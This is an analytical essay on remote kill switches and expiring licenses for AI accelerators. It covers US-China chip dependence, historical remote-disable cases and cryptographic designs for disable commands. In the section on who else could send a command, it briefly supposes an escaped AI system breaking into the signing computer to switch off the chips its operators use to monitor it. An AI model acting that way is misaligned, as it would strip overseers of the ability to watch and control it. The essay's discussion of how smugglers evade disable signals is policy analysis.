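Remote locks can also help owners whose equipment is stolen. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but the harvesters wouldn't start because someone had locked them remotely. This account comes from a CNN report, republished by CTV News, that relies on one unnamed contact and doesn't identify who locked the machines. Farm Equipment, a trade publication,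 says the dealer did. The contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still sell the machines for parts.

Chipmaking machines in Taiwan may have an off switch of much greater military importance. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its customer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that both companies had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do so (republished by TechCentral, 2024).

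Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and nobody has used the reported switch. According to TNW (2024), ASML could supposedly trigger it through the software updates the machines need for maintenance. ASML declined to comment to TNW. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said that a military invasion would leave TSMC's factory "non-operable" (insideHPC, 2024). But he may not have been thinking of a switch, since the machines need regular servicing and would presumably break down without it.

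After an invasion, TSMC would presumably want the captured machines to stop as much as ASML would. But a switch that works through updates could also work in peacetime, when their interests could diverge. TSMC therefore has to trust ASML, and the Dutch government that regulates it, not to use the switch in another dispute. A buyer state would face the same problem if a seller offered it AI chips with a switch meant only for use after capture.

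### The F-35 rumor

In early 2025 a rumor spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German arms company, said it might be "more than just a rumor" but didn't elaborate, according to The Defense Post. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied on 18 March that "there is no kill switch", quoted in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. Switzerland's defense department had already said that nobody could block its jets from outside. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a switch.

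The jets' dependence on American support is much better documented. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, says that the American services and foreign operators share a global pool of spare parts, which the prime contractor manages. It also calls the software for maintenance, mission planning and supplies "integral" to the aircraft, including those sold abroad. Defense-Aerospace's *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations*, a critical account in the trade press, adds that laboratories in the United States prepare the data files the jets use to identify radar signals.

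An analyst quoted in Fortune (2025) thinks that delays to updates controlled by the United States could eventually make an ally's whole F-35 fleet inoperable. This hasn't happened to any ally, so how long it would take is uncertain. Even in the American fleet, only about one in four F-35s was ready for all its possible missions at any given time in fiscal 2025, partly because of software problems and parts shortages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. An ally that lost American support would probably do worse.

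An AI accelerator is much easier to keep running than a combat aircraft. It doesn't need new data on enemy radar, and a large fleet of accelerators wears out slowly. Withdrawing support would therefore do less harm to a data center than to an air force.

### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

Starlink and Microsoft could cut users off quickly because those users depended on satellites or servers that the supplier operated. Today's AI chips don't depend on the seller in that way. A country that rents its AI computing from a foreign cloud company is more like those users, because the company can refuse service without any special feature in the chips.

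Someone with access to Viasat's management network stopped tens of thousands of modems in under an hour. Installed chips could be stopped as quickly if they accepted a disable signal. In the blockade scenario, the seller state might be able to stop most of the buyer state's chips on day 0 if the chips were online and the seller knew how to address them.

The buyer state could find it harder to recover than most users in these cases did. Viasat's customers received new modems, Nayara found another communications provider, and Russian troops went back to radio and cable. A blockaded country couldn't import replacement accelerators and might have no other computers capable of the same work. Its recovery would depend largely on whether its own engineers could reverse the shutdown, the way a factory reset restored the modems.

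None of the confirmed cases involved a government ordering one of its companies to disable a rival state's lawfully bought equipment during a war. Musk apparently gave his 2022 order on his own initiative, and it affected troops his government supported. SAP was obeying sanctions against a single company. The cases are good evidence that suppliers and intruders can stop equipment from a distance, but we can infer little from them about how often a government would choose to do so.

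These cases also provide little evidence about the military value of disabling AI chips. Most of the battlefield evidence concerns the loss of communications, which an army notices within minutes. A country that lost its AI chips might not feel the effect at the front for weeks or months, unless its forces were already using them to run the war.

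## Whether disabling a rival's chips would work as a weapon

A seller state that could disable a rival's AI chips wouldn't necessarily gain much by doing it. For the switch to be a useful weapon, five things have to be true:

1. Control: the seller state can compel the manufacturer to disable the chips, or holds the keys itself.
2. Dependence: much of the buyer state's important computing runs on those chips.
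3. Urgency: losing that computing would hurt while the crisis lasts.
4. Recovery: the buyer state couldn't quickly restore it with domestic chips, spares, foreign cloud services or repairs.
5. Cost: the seller state would think the gain worth the price.

The argument also depends on chips having a disable command or an expiring license, and nobody has shown that today's AI chips have either. Most of the evidence concerns the United States as seller and China as buyer, so the discussion starts with those two countries.

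### Control over the manufacturer

Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, argues that in wartime the US government could plausibly order American companies to disable chips abroad, though he admits that this would be difficult. He sees this as a case of weaponized interdependence, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's term for a state using its control of a hub in an economic network to coerce others. The hub here is chip design, which American companies dominate. Washington used that position in August 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. Taiwanese and South Korean companies that kept supplying Huawei risked losing American software and equipment.

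That measure stopped companies from selling something, as sanctions normally do. An order to sabotage equipment that customers already own would be more unusual. Nvidia could challenge it in court or stall. If an engineer leaked the plan, the buyer state would have time to disconnect its chips.

These obstacles matter much less if the chips need operating licenses. The government would only have to forbid Nvidia to issue new ones, much as sanctions stopped SAP from supporting Nayara. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one such scheme, in which governments or an international body could refuse renewals long after the chips were installed. If the seller state's own regulator signs the licenses, the government doesn't need to compel a company.

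A state might even gain control of a rival's chips without legal authority over the license issuer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider letting rival blocs design security parts for each other's chips. They advise against this for the processor that enforces licenses, because the bloc that designed it could plant flaws and use them to restrict the other's chips.

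Control is therefore the best supported of the five premises, at least when the seller state or one of its companies issues the licenses. Ansari considers this concentration of power, rather than any technical difficulty, the main objection to remote disablement because many states will find it unacceptable.

### How much of China's computing is American

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power available to China by source, in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100.

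| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

If the rented chips are excluded, American chips provide about half of the computing inside China. The share could be as low as a third or as high as three-quarters if the errors in these estimates were all in the same direction. Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on indictments and press investigations, estimates smuggled computing at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

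Chinese buyers are moving towards domestic chips, but analysts disagree about how fast. Nvidia had 34% of shipments in the first half of 2026, or 678,000 chips, and Huawei had 28%, according to data from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Tom's Hardware, reports a forecast from TrendForce, another research firm, that foreign suppliers will have only about 10% of 2026 sales. Part of the gap may come from differences in what the firms count. TrendForce's forecast covers high-end chips, and IDC doesn't say which Nvidia products are in its figure or whether it includes smuggled ones.

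China's dependence on American chips could also rise again. American companies have approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 chips, including Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD model, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. An H200 does roughly as much arithmetic as an H100, so delivering all 880,000 chips would about double the computing power China has from American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

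But a state that wanted this weapon would have to add a switch to new chips and then get its rival to buy them. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that would be difficult. Smuggled chips provide about half of the computing power from American chips in China, so if licenses stopped them in peacetime, there would be much less to disable in a war.

The Chinese state's own computing is probably less exposed than the national average. IDC counts graphics processors, the kind Nvidia makes, separately from other AI accelerators. Huawei and three other Chinese companies supply 95% of those other accelerators, which government agencies, internet companies and telecoms providers are adopting.

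The United States can restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips without a remote off switch. In Johor, a Malaysian data-center hub, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of capacity, according to The Korea Times. An American rule issued in mid-November 2026 already requires overseas data centers with customers in China to identify their end users. Disabling the chips would also hurt the Malaysian and other companies that own them.

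China's dependence on American chips is well documented, but no one can yet remotely disable the chips it depends on. We can only guess whether China would ever buy enough chips that can be disabled to become dependent on them.

### What would stop working, and when

AI developers use chips to train new models and to run existing ones. Suppose the buyer state in the blockade scenario uses 60,000 of its 100,000 accelerators for training and the other 40,000 to run models that plan supply routes, search intercepted messages and answer businesses' questions.

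If the seller state disables everything on day 0, those services stop immediately. Training stops too, but that only delays models that nobody is using yet. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from a recent copy if they found other chips.

A partial shutdown would be much easier to withstand. If the seller state disabled half the fleet, the buyer state could use 40,000 of the remaining 50,000 chips for services and the other 10,000 for training. Engineers would need time to move the work, but most of the lasting damage would be to training, which matters least in a war of a few weeks.

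Chinese chips are also further along in running models than in training them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on them. Their role in V4's training is less clear. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages, from an expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of fragments of text, to cheaper refinement later. Reuters reported that Huawei's chips were used for some of the training, but Huawei didn't specify which stage.

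Chinese developers also still pay a lot for American hardware. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $1 million on the Chinese gray market, well above the normal price, according to 莊, in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*, a Chinese-language news report. The report cites this as evidence that Chinese companies cannot yet replace Nvidia for the most demanding training. China would therefore find the computing for this training hardest to replace, but could also go without it the longest.

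Disabling a rival's chips could work better as a weapon if its military used them. In *'Kill switch'*, an opinion piece in an Indian newspaper, Sharma fears that a manufacturer could be made to switch off the chips in an active defense system. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites an estimate that data-center accelerators are less than 1% of high-end chips, and a switch in an accelerator such as the H200 wouldn't disable the processors inside a radar or a missile. It could stop a data center that analyzes satellite images for the army. The Pentagon has linked some of the approved Chinese buyers to China's military, though those links don't show what the chips would be used for.

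There seems to be no public estimate of how much Chinese logistics, intelligence work or industry relies on American accelerators day to day, so the urgency premise is mostly conjecture. It is more plausible in a long war, or in a race where both governments believe a few months' lead in AI would be decisive.

### Replacing the lost computing

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. At that rate, replacing the computing power of all the American chips now in China, lawful and smuggled, would take about a year. Huawei's output is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship, which is a serious handicap in a race to build the best models, but to recover from a shutdown China would only have to replace what it had lost.

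A war could slow Huawei's production of AI chips. These chips need fast memory that Chinese factories produce only in small amounts, and about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Forecasts from Bernstein, an investment research firm, sound much more optimistic. According to 莊, Bernstein expects domestic suppliers to meet 39% of China's demand in 2026 and more than 100% by 2028. Bernstein compares supply with what Chinese customers want to buy, not with Nvidia's output, so both forecasts could be right. If Bernstein is right, an off switch in American chips will be much less useful against China by the end of the decade.

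China's best response in the first weeks would be to reassign the chips it still had. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, all of it from Huawei chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is roughly four-fifths of the computing power that the whole fleet in the blockade scenario would have if it consisted of H200s. A government at war could hand such a site to the army and make commercial users wait. Software written for Nvidia's chips would have to be adapted, which might take weeks, but military planners would not have to wait a year for new chips.

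The other ways to recover look weaker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, and the United States could cut Chinese users off from most foreign cloud services. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair its hardware. Whether they could unlock a disabled chip depends on its design.

A state that plans to start a war can move its important work onto domestic chips beforehand, whereas a state that is attacked may have no warning. This makes remote disablement more useful for crippling a victim than for punishing an aggressor.

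There is good evidence that China couldn't soon replace all the computing power it gets from American chips. The evidence that it couldn't restore the part it needed most urgently is much weaker. A country that buys American chips and has no chip industry of its own would have far more trouble recovering.

### Whether it would be worth the cost

The seller state might be able to use this weapon only once. Afterwards the buyer state would stop trusting any chip from that source, and its engineers would have thousands of disabled chips to study. Other buyers would also know about the weapon.

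*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China, while South Korean companies would gain about $21 billion and European ones $15 billion. Long works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and wants export controls kept to a minimum, and the model covers all semiconductors, not just AI chips. In a war, most sales to China would disappear anyway. Using the switch would cost American companies additional sales if customers in India, Europe or the Gulf decided that their chips might be disabled next, and that loss is much harder to estimate.

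China could also retaliate. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns about Chinese-made circuit boards in electronics sold around the world and says American manufacturers may soon need Chinese supplies of older, simpler chips for a wide variety of devices. China probably has more to lose in a general fight over chips, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States. But retaliation would still hurt American manufacturers and voters, and a president would have to take that into account.

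The risk of escalation is harder to judge. The same chips may run both military planning and hospital software, so the other side could treat a shutdown as an attack on civilians. Disabling China's chips could also weaken its restraint, since the threat of losing them would no longer deter it. Lawfare suggests that export controls may be weakening a similar restraint, Taiwan's "silicon shield", in which Taiwan's chip industry is thought to deter a Chinese attack because the attack would disrupt supplies that China needs.

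Whether the gain outweighs these costs depends mostly on the size of the conflict. A government already losing ships and soldiers might not care much about Nvidia's sales in Europe, but one in a standoff that both sides still hope to end peacefully would probably not disable its rival's chips. No government has had to make this choice, so the cost premise is mostly a guess about how future leaders would act.

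### Allies, Gulf states and buyers of Chinese chips

The countries most vulnerable to having their chips disabled by the United States are not the ones most likely to fight it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that could resent limits on their access to advanced chips. Neither has a domestic supplier comparable to Huawei, so neither could quickly replace disabled chips. But it is hard to see what the United States would gain by disabling data centers in friendly countries, when American companies helped build many of those data centers.

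Europe is in a similar position. The EU has committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but it is on course for only 11.7%, according to Kellerman. He thinks tracking and disabling features would make this dependence much riskier, and European governments already worry about American control of the F-35's software and supplies. They could retaliate strongly through ASML, which the makers of advanced American chips can't do without. The greater danger for Europe is a shutdown during a bitter dispute over trade or territory, rather than during a war.

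China could plausibly control the chips it sells, since Beijing has at least as much power over Huawei as Washington has over Nvidia. But disabling chips only works as a weapon if the target depends on them. Few countries are likely to run important computing on Huawei's AI chips soon, because the company can't meet demand at home, and the United States hardly needs them. Kellerman warns that this could change if Chinese companies overtake American ones, and that Americans would then have the same worries about the chips they use.

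A smaller country that bought Huawei chips to avoid ones the United States could disable would still depend on a foreign supplier. It might do better to buy both Huawei and American chips. If each supplied half its computing, neither supplier could disable more than half, though any work that couldn't move from the disabled chips to the others would stop.

### Refusing renewal in peacetime

A seller state can use operating licenses to pressure a buyer state for concessions without a war. Suppose that six months before the blockade, the seller's government tells the buyer that it will renew the licenses for the 100,000 accelerators only if the buyer cancels a port deal with a rival power. The buyer then has to decide whether the port is worth the risk of losing the use of the accelerators, even though all of them are still running.

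Such a threat depends on fewer conditions than a wartime attack does. The seller state can wait, so the harm doesn't have to arrive within days. It can refuse renewal for 5,000 chips as a warning, then restore them if it gets its way. It can also say it is only reviewing the customer's compliance with the rules. The scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let the issuer consider current risk levels and legal status at each renewal. Those are sensible grounds for refusing a dangerous user, but a government could stretch them to cover a country whose foreign policy it disliked.

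The buyer state also has more time to order other chips, move work to another country's cloud or offer a concession on something it cares less about. Each threat gives other customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Threats therefore work best when the seller state makes them rarely and against buyers with few alternatives, which describes the Gulf states better than China.

Peacetime coercion is probably the more realistic danger for most buyers. It resembles sanctions, which governments often impose, and a seller state could justify it more easily than an attack on a rival's data centers. But no state has yet tried it with AI chip licenses, so it is unknown how much a buyer would concede.

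### Sabotage as a way to prevent a race

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the ability to sabotage a rival's AI could make the world safer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance by building a far more capable AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state knows this, so none has much to gain from racing ahead.

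The threatened sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The three want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance and to spare data centers that only run everyday AI services. They separately discuss chips that lock themselves or need periodic authorization, as a way to keep advanced computing from spreading to dangerous users.

A switch could still fit into their deterrence scheme. It is less violent than a missile strike and could delay a training run for months, which is long enough to matter in an AI race even if it wouldn't decide a war. If the issuer knew which chips were doing the training, it could disable only those.

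But the threat would be one-sided. Washington might be able to disable American chips in China, but Beijing would have no equivalent switch for data centers in the United States, where 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up, according to Epoch AI. China would have to rely on cyberattacks or missiles, which are riskier to use. An American government that felt safe from sabotage might race harder to develop AI. China could also run its most important project on Huawei chips, which the American switch wouldn't affect. If both states agreed to share a veto instead, they would avoid some of these problems.

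In their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt the broader idea. Kellerman objects that tools meant to help enemies avoid a shared catastrophe would in practice give the United States more power to coerce.

### The temptation to use it early

The switch also can't deter the buyer state unless the buyer state knows about it, but once the seller state reveals it, the buyer state will start looking for a way to remove it. The switch may therefore be more useful if kept hidden for a surprise attack than if revealed as a threat.

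A simple calculation shows why this is dangerous. Let G be the net gain from using the switch today, after subtracting the costs. Let W be what it would be worth in a later war, p the chance that the war happens, and s the chance that the switch still works by then. Waiting is worth p × s × W, so a government that thinks only about these quantities will act now if

G > p × s × W.

Suppose that W is 100, p is one half and G is 20. If the switch has a 90% chance of surviving until the war, waiting is worth 45, so the government waits. If inspectors are about to find the switch and its chance of surviving drops to 20%, waiting is worth 10 and using it today looks better, even though the rival's behavior has not become more threatening. This calculation leaves out the risk that using the switch would itself start the war, which a careful government would weigh very heavily against using it.

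Domestic chip production can also lower s, as discovery can. If China is on course to meet its own demand for chips by 2028, as Bernstein expects, a seller state might feel that it had to use its advantage soon or lose it. The buyer state can foresee this too, so it has a reason to postpone any confrontation until it can supply itself.

The pressure should be weaker with an openly declared license. The buyer state already knows about it, so the seller loses power only as fast as the buyer can find other chips. That usually takes years, while an engineer who finds a hidden command might be able to block it in an afternoon.

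## Commands that switch a chip off

An active disable signal stops a working chip only if it reaches the chip, whereas an expiring license stops the chip unless a renewal arrives.

Nobody has shown that any AI chip on sale accepts a command to switch itself off, and Nvidia again denied in December 2025 that its chips do, according to Wccftech. The steps below therefore describe what a designer would have to build. Some of them come from household electricity meters. Utilities were starting to fit these meters with remote off switches when *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) examined the dangers.

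### From the decision to the stopped chip

Suppose that on day 0 of the blockade, the seller's government decides to stop one accelerator in a commercial data center in the buyer state. If a regulator holds the signing key, it can authorize the command itself. Otherwise the government has to order the manufacturer to authorize it.

The message must contain the chip's identity number, the instruction to stop, and a serial number higher than that of any earlier command to the same chip. A computer then signs the message with the private key. Anderson and Fuloria outline a similar scheme for electricity meters. In it, the electricity company sends a meter a secret key in a signed, encrypted message, then uses that key to authenticate short "off" and "on" commands.

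The message crosses the internet to the data center, passes through the firewall that filters incoming traffic, and reaches the server that holds the chip. Software on the server sends it to the chip's security processor. The data center's operator controls everything between the firewall and the chip, and can block the message anywhere on that path.

The security processor checks the signature against a public key stored in the chip. It also checks that the identity number matches the chip's and that the serial number is new. Without the serial number check, anyone who recorded an old command could use it to stop the chip again after the seller had switched it back on.

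If the message passes these checks, the chip carries out the command. It might shut down completely, but Sharma lists other possibilities, such as blocking certain kinds of work or switching to a restricted mode that it can't leave. Designers already know how to make a chip stop suddenly, since chips can shut down when they overheat. A single stopped chip can interrupt a training job that runs on thousands, until engineers replace it and restart the job from a saved copy.

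### Temporary stops, permanent damage and broadcasts

If the chip records an "off" command only in its working memory, the owner can undo it by turning the power off and on. A designer who wanted the chip to stay off would store the record in memory that survives a loss of power, so that only a signed "on" command could clear it.

An attacker can make a shutdown last even longer. Anderson and Fuloria describe an attacker who switches off electricity meters and then sends a command that replaces their cryptographic keys with new ones the utility doesn't have. The meters are undamaged, but the utility can't switch them back on.

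A command could also destroy the chip. Ansari describes how, in some flexHEG designs, the device permanently disables the chip by blowing microscopic fuses if someone tries to break into it. A disable command could in principle trigger the same circuit. A country under blockade might not notice much difference at first, because only the seller could undo a reversible shutdown. But if the shutdown were permanent, the seller couldn't offer to switch the accelerators back on in return for a ceasefire.

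The seller could stop all 100,000 accelerators by signing a separate message for each. An ordinary server could sign them all within a minute, but the seller would need every chip's identity number. Alternatively, the manufacturer could design the chips to obey a broadcast, a single message that stops every chip of that model.

A broadcast would be dangerous for the seller too. Until it expired, anyone who obtained a copy could send it to any chip of the same model, including those in the seller's own country. A message addressed to a single chip limits this risk because it can't stop any other.

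### Connected and air-gapped sites

A command could reach a connected cloud data center in minutes, as the attack on Viasat's modems suggests.

Some data centers already run Nvidia monitoring software that exchanges messages with the company's servers. The software's location feature measures how long this communication takes, according to The Decoder. Nvidia says its servers can't send data back to the chip or switch anything off through the software, TechRound reports.

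Sharma claims that chipmakers can shut chips down through such tracking systems. But the same article explains that a chip's readings don't shut it down unless another function, such as one in the firmware, acts on them. Nvidia would have to add such a function to turn its monitoring tool into a kill switch.

If Nvidia's tool could switch chips off, it would most easily reach those of lawful customers, since smugglers can choose not to install it. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for overseas cloud companies that refuse to install the tool, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

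The command may never reach an air-gapped military site. Someone would have to carry it in on a storage device, perhaps inside a driver update, and staff who expected an attack would stop installing updates.

Suppose 80,000 of the buyer state's accelerators are in connected data centers and 20,000 are in air-gapped military ones. A shutdown signal might stop the 80,000 within an hour and leave the military's 20,000 running. The shutdown would hurt banks and hospitals more than the army, so it would be likely to anger the population without weakening the army much.

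### Why the signal misses smuggled chips

James Petrie, who also worked on the flexHEG proposal, considered using off signals to enforce rules on AI chips and rejected the idea. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, he writes that there is "not a reliable way to send an 'off' signal" to chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and not connected to the internet.

Someone holding a smuggled chip can cheaply keep a switch-off command from reaching it. The seller may know the chip's identity number from factory records, but can't tell from that number which network the chip is on. The holder can also disconnect the chip from outside networks. If the designer adds a radio receiver, the holder can put the server in a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

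Petrie therefore proposes circuits that stop the chip unless it has recently received permission. His earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), also relied on expiring licenses, so a regulator could stop a chip by not renewing its license.

In the blockade scenario, the signal does badly on both measures. If all 100,000 lawful chips are online and the seller has their identity numbers from sales records, the signal could stop most of them on day 0. The 1,000 diverted chips are behind a smuggler's firewall, so they keep running for about three years, the same as without the signal.

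The signal also adds the least against lawful owners, on whom it works best, because a government can usually enforce its rules by fining them or refusing them further chips. A government needs a technical control mainly for people it can't penalize in these ways, and they are the most likely to have disconnected their chips. An active disable signal is therefore much better suited to sabotage than to enforcement.

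### Diverted chips that the signal might reach

That conclusion is weaker for chips that must be online to be useful. NPR describes Chinese companies renting restricted American chips in overseas data centers. The companies can't use these chips without a connection, so a disable signal might be able to reach them.

In that case, though, the government can usually identify the data center and order its owner to drop the customer. That leaves the chips free for lawful work, while a disable signal would stop them for everyone. The signal would be more useful if the owner were helping the customer evade the rules. But the owner could then set the firewall to admit the customer's traffic and block the manufacturer's, so the signal would not reach the chips even though the customer could still use them.

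Nvidia could also disable chips through software updates. It typically bundles its chips' firmware with driver releases, so it could include a list of diverted chips in each new release and program the firmware not to run on them. This could work well against the 1,000 chips if Nvidia knew their identity numbers, and it wouldn't affect chips that weren't on the list. The smuggler could keep using an old driver, but would then miss security fixes and support for newer AI software, which might be tolerable for a year or two.

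A signal can also work against people who don't expect it. The thieves who took John Deere harvesters from Melitopol apparently learned of the remote lock only when the machines wouldn't start. Similarly, a small company that bought diverted chips without knowing their history might leave them online. But once a law required such a switch, any competent smuggler would know to disconnect the chips before turning them on.

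Legally sold chips aren't certain to stop either. A buyer state that expected the blockade could have its data centers block all traffic from the manufacturer. Disabling chips remotely therefore depends on surprise, or on owners who can't tell a dangerous message from an ordinary one.

### Who else could send the command

A disable mechanism could be dangerous even if the seller state never meant to use it. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors or AI systems that had escaped control might misuse it, which they think could cause large financial losses and even put lives at risk. They recommend that any government that wants remote enforcement restrict it to particular situations, such as those where acting fast is especially valuable.

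Anderson and Fuloria described a possible attack on electricity meters. In their scenario, an attacker takes over the central control system and cuts power to tens of millions of homes. Electricians and householders bypass the meters with cables, some people die, and replacing the meters takes years. The attacker might be a hostile state or a terrorist group, but could also be a disgruntled former employee who switches off a few meters and demands a ransom to spare the rest.

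With AI chips, the attacker could also start a conflict between two governments. If a third state stole the seller's signing key and used it to stop the buyer's chips, the commands would carry valid signatures, because a signature shows which key signed a message but not who used the key. During a blockade, the buyer state would almost certainly blame the seller.

The danger from AI systems is more speculative. An AI system that broke into the computer that signs these commands could in theory switch off the chips its operators were using to monitor it. Nobody can test this on AI chips yet, because none is known to accept such a command.

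Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, compares a chip with a kill switch to a car that the seller can brake remotely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The comparison is fair for a shutdown signal that only the manufacturer can send, but less so for one that the owner can delay or refuse.

### What safeguards would cost enforcement

A government could tell buyers about the signal and build in safeguards to protect them. These measures would not make a hidden chip easier to reach. Wherever possible, the chip would have to enforce the safeguards in circuits that no update can change. Otherwise, a seller that signs the firmware could remove them in its next release.

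One safeguard is to require several signatures on a command. Sastry and colleagues compare shared control over AI chips to the locks on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorized person to open. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that taking over another company's meters could require signatures from two companies, or from a company and the regulator. Ansari notes that proposals to make several countries agree before anyone disables an AI chip are still only concepts.

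If a command to switch off chips needs several signatures, a thief with only one key can't issue it. This requirement protects the buyer state from the seller only if at least one of the required signers would refuse to help attack it. If the buyer state holds one of the required keys, it can block an attack on all 100,000 chips by refusing to sign, but it can also refuse in order to protect a smuggler it favors. Even honest signers need time to examine the evidence, and a diverted shipment can disappear in the meantime.

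A mandatory delay gives the owner a warning. Anderson and Fuloria recommend that a meter notify the household and wait perhaps 14 days before it switches to prepayment, so that an attack using that feature would become obvious before it took effect. If an AI chip had to receive a second command after 14 days, the buyer state could disconnect its fleet in the meantime and lose no chips. If the countdown ran inside the chip after a single command, disconnecting wouldn't help, but the buyer state would have two weeks to negotiate or move its most important work to other chips.

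The smuggler gets the same two weeks, so the delay rules out rapid enforcement, which Sastry and colleagues give as an example of where such a switch might be worth having. Designers would also have to look for ways around the delay. Anderson and Fuloria point out that a company could effectively switch off a meter by setting the price so high that the customer's credit ran out. Similarly, a command to slow an AI chip almost to a standstill would have to be subject to the same delay.

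A daily limit on disabling chips would hinder enforcement less than it would hinder an attack on a country's whole fleet, because smuggled shipments are usually much smaller. Suppose a country has 100,000 lawful accelerators and 1,000 smuggled ones, and the seller can disable only 500 chips a day. The seller would need 200 days to disable all the lawful chips and would have disabled 15,000 after a month. It could disable the smuggled chips in two days if it could reach them. An attack within the limit might still do disproportionate damage, because the seller could choose chips that were all working on one important training job and keep interrupting it.

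A chip can't enforce a limit on how many chips are switched off by itself, because it has no record of how many others have stopped. For electricity meters, Anderson and Fuloria suggest building the regulator's key into equipment that normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day. For AI chips, the buyer state would have to trust that the seller hadn't built another signing device without the limit. It would be safer if every command also needed a signature from a device that the buyer state had inspected and a neutral country held.

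The strongest protection is a physical disconnect, such as a circuit-board switch that cuts off the part of the chip that receives disable commands. The owner of a lawful chip could use it on day 0 and keep computing. But a smuggler could use it too, so disable commands would no longer work for enforcement. Anderson and Fuloria reject an emergency "on" switch for every household because criminals could similarly use it to get around prepayment.

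They mention that prepayment meters commonly have a more limited override, a button that supplies about 20 extra kilowatt-hours when the credit runs out. An AI chip could have a similar reserve that let its owner ignore a disable command for, say, 60 days in total. In the blockade scenario, the buyer state's whole fleet would keep running for those 60 days, but any diverted chips that the signal reached would also run for another 60 days.

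## Licenses that expire

A smuggler can block a disable signal from reaching a chip, but can't forge a license that only the issuer can sign. The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) likened such licenses to the product keys that unlock paid software.

Offline licensing now also appears in plans for AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which three include licensing through firmware and four include kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten expect licensing to reduce the work of inspectors, who might otherwise need constant access to the chips.

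An expiring license can be almost as dangerous to a lawful buyer as a disable signal, or much less dangerous, depending mainly on how long the license lasts, what uses it up and whether the buyer can keep spares.

### One renewal, step by step

James Petrie describes the process in most detail in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. There, an accelerator that is running low on permission renews it like this:

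1. The chip produces a fresh random number.
2. The owner passes the number to the issuer, over a network or on a storage device.
3. The issuer decides whether the chip may go on working. If so, it signs a license for that random number with its private key.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. It also checks that the license matches the number it produced.
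5. If the license passes, the chip raises its allowance, which is a stored count of the operations it may still perform.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops.

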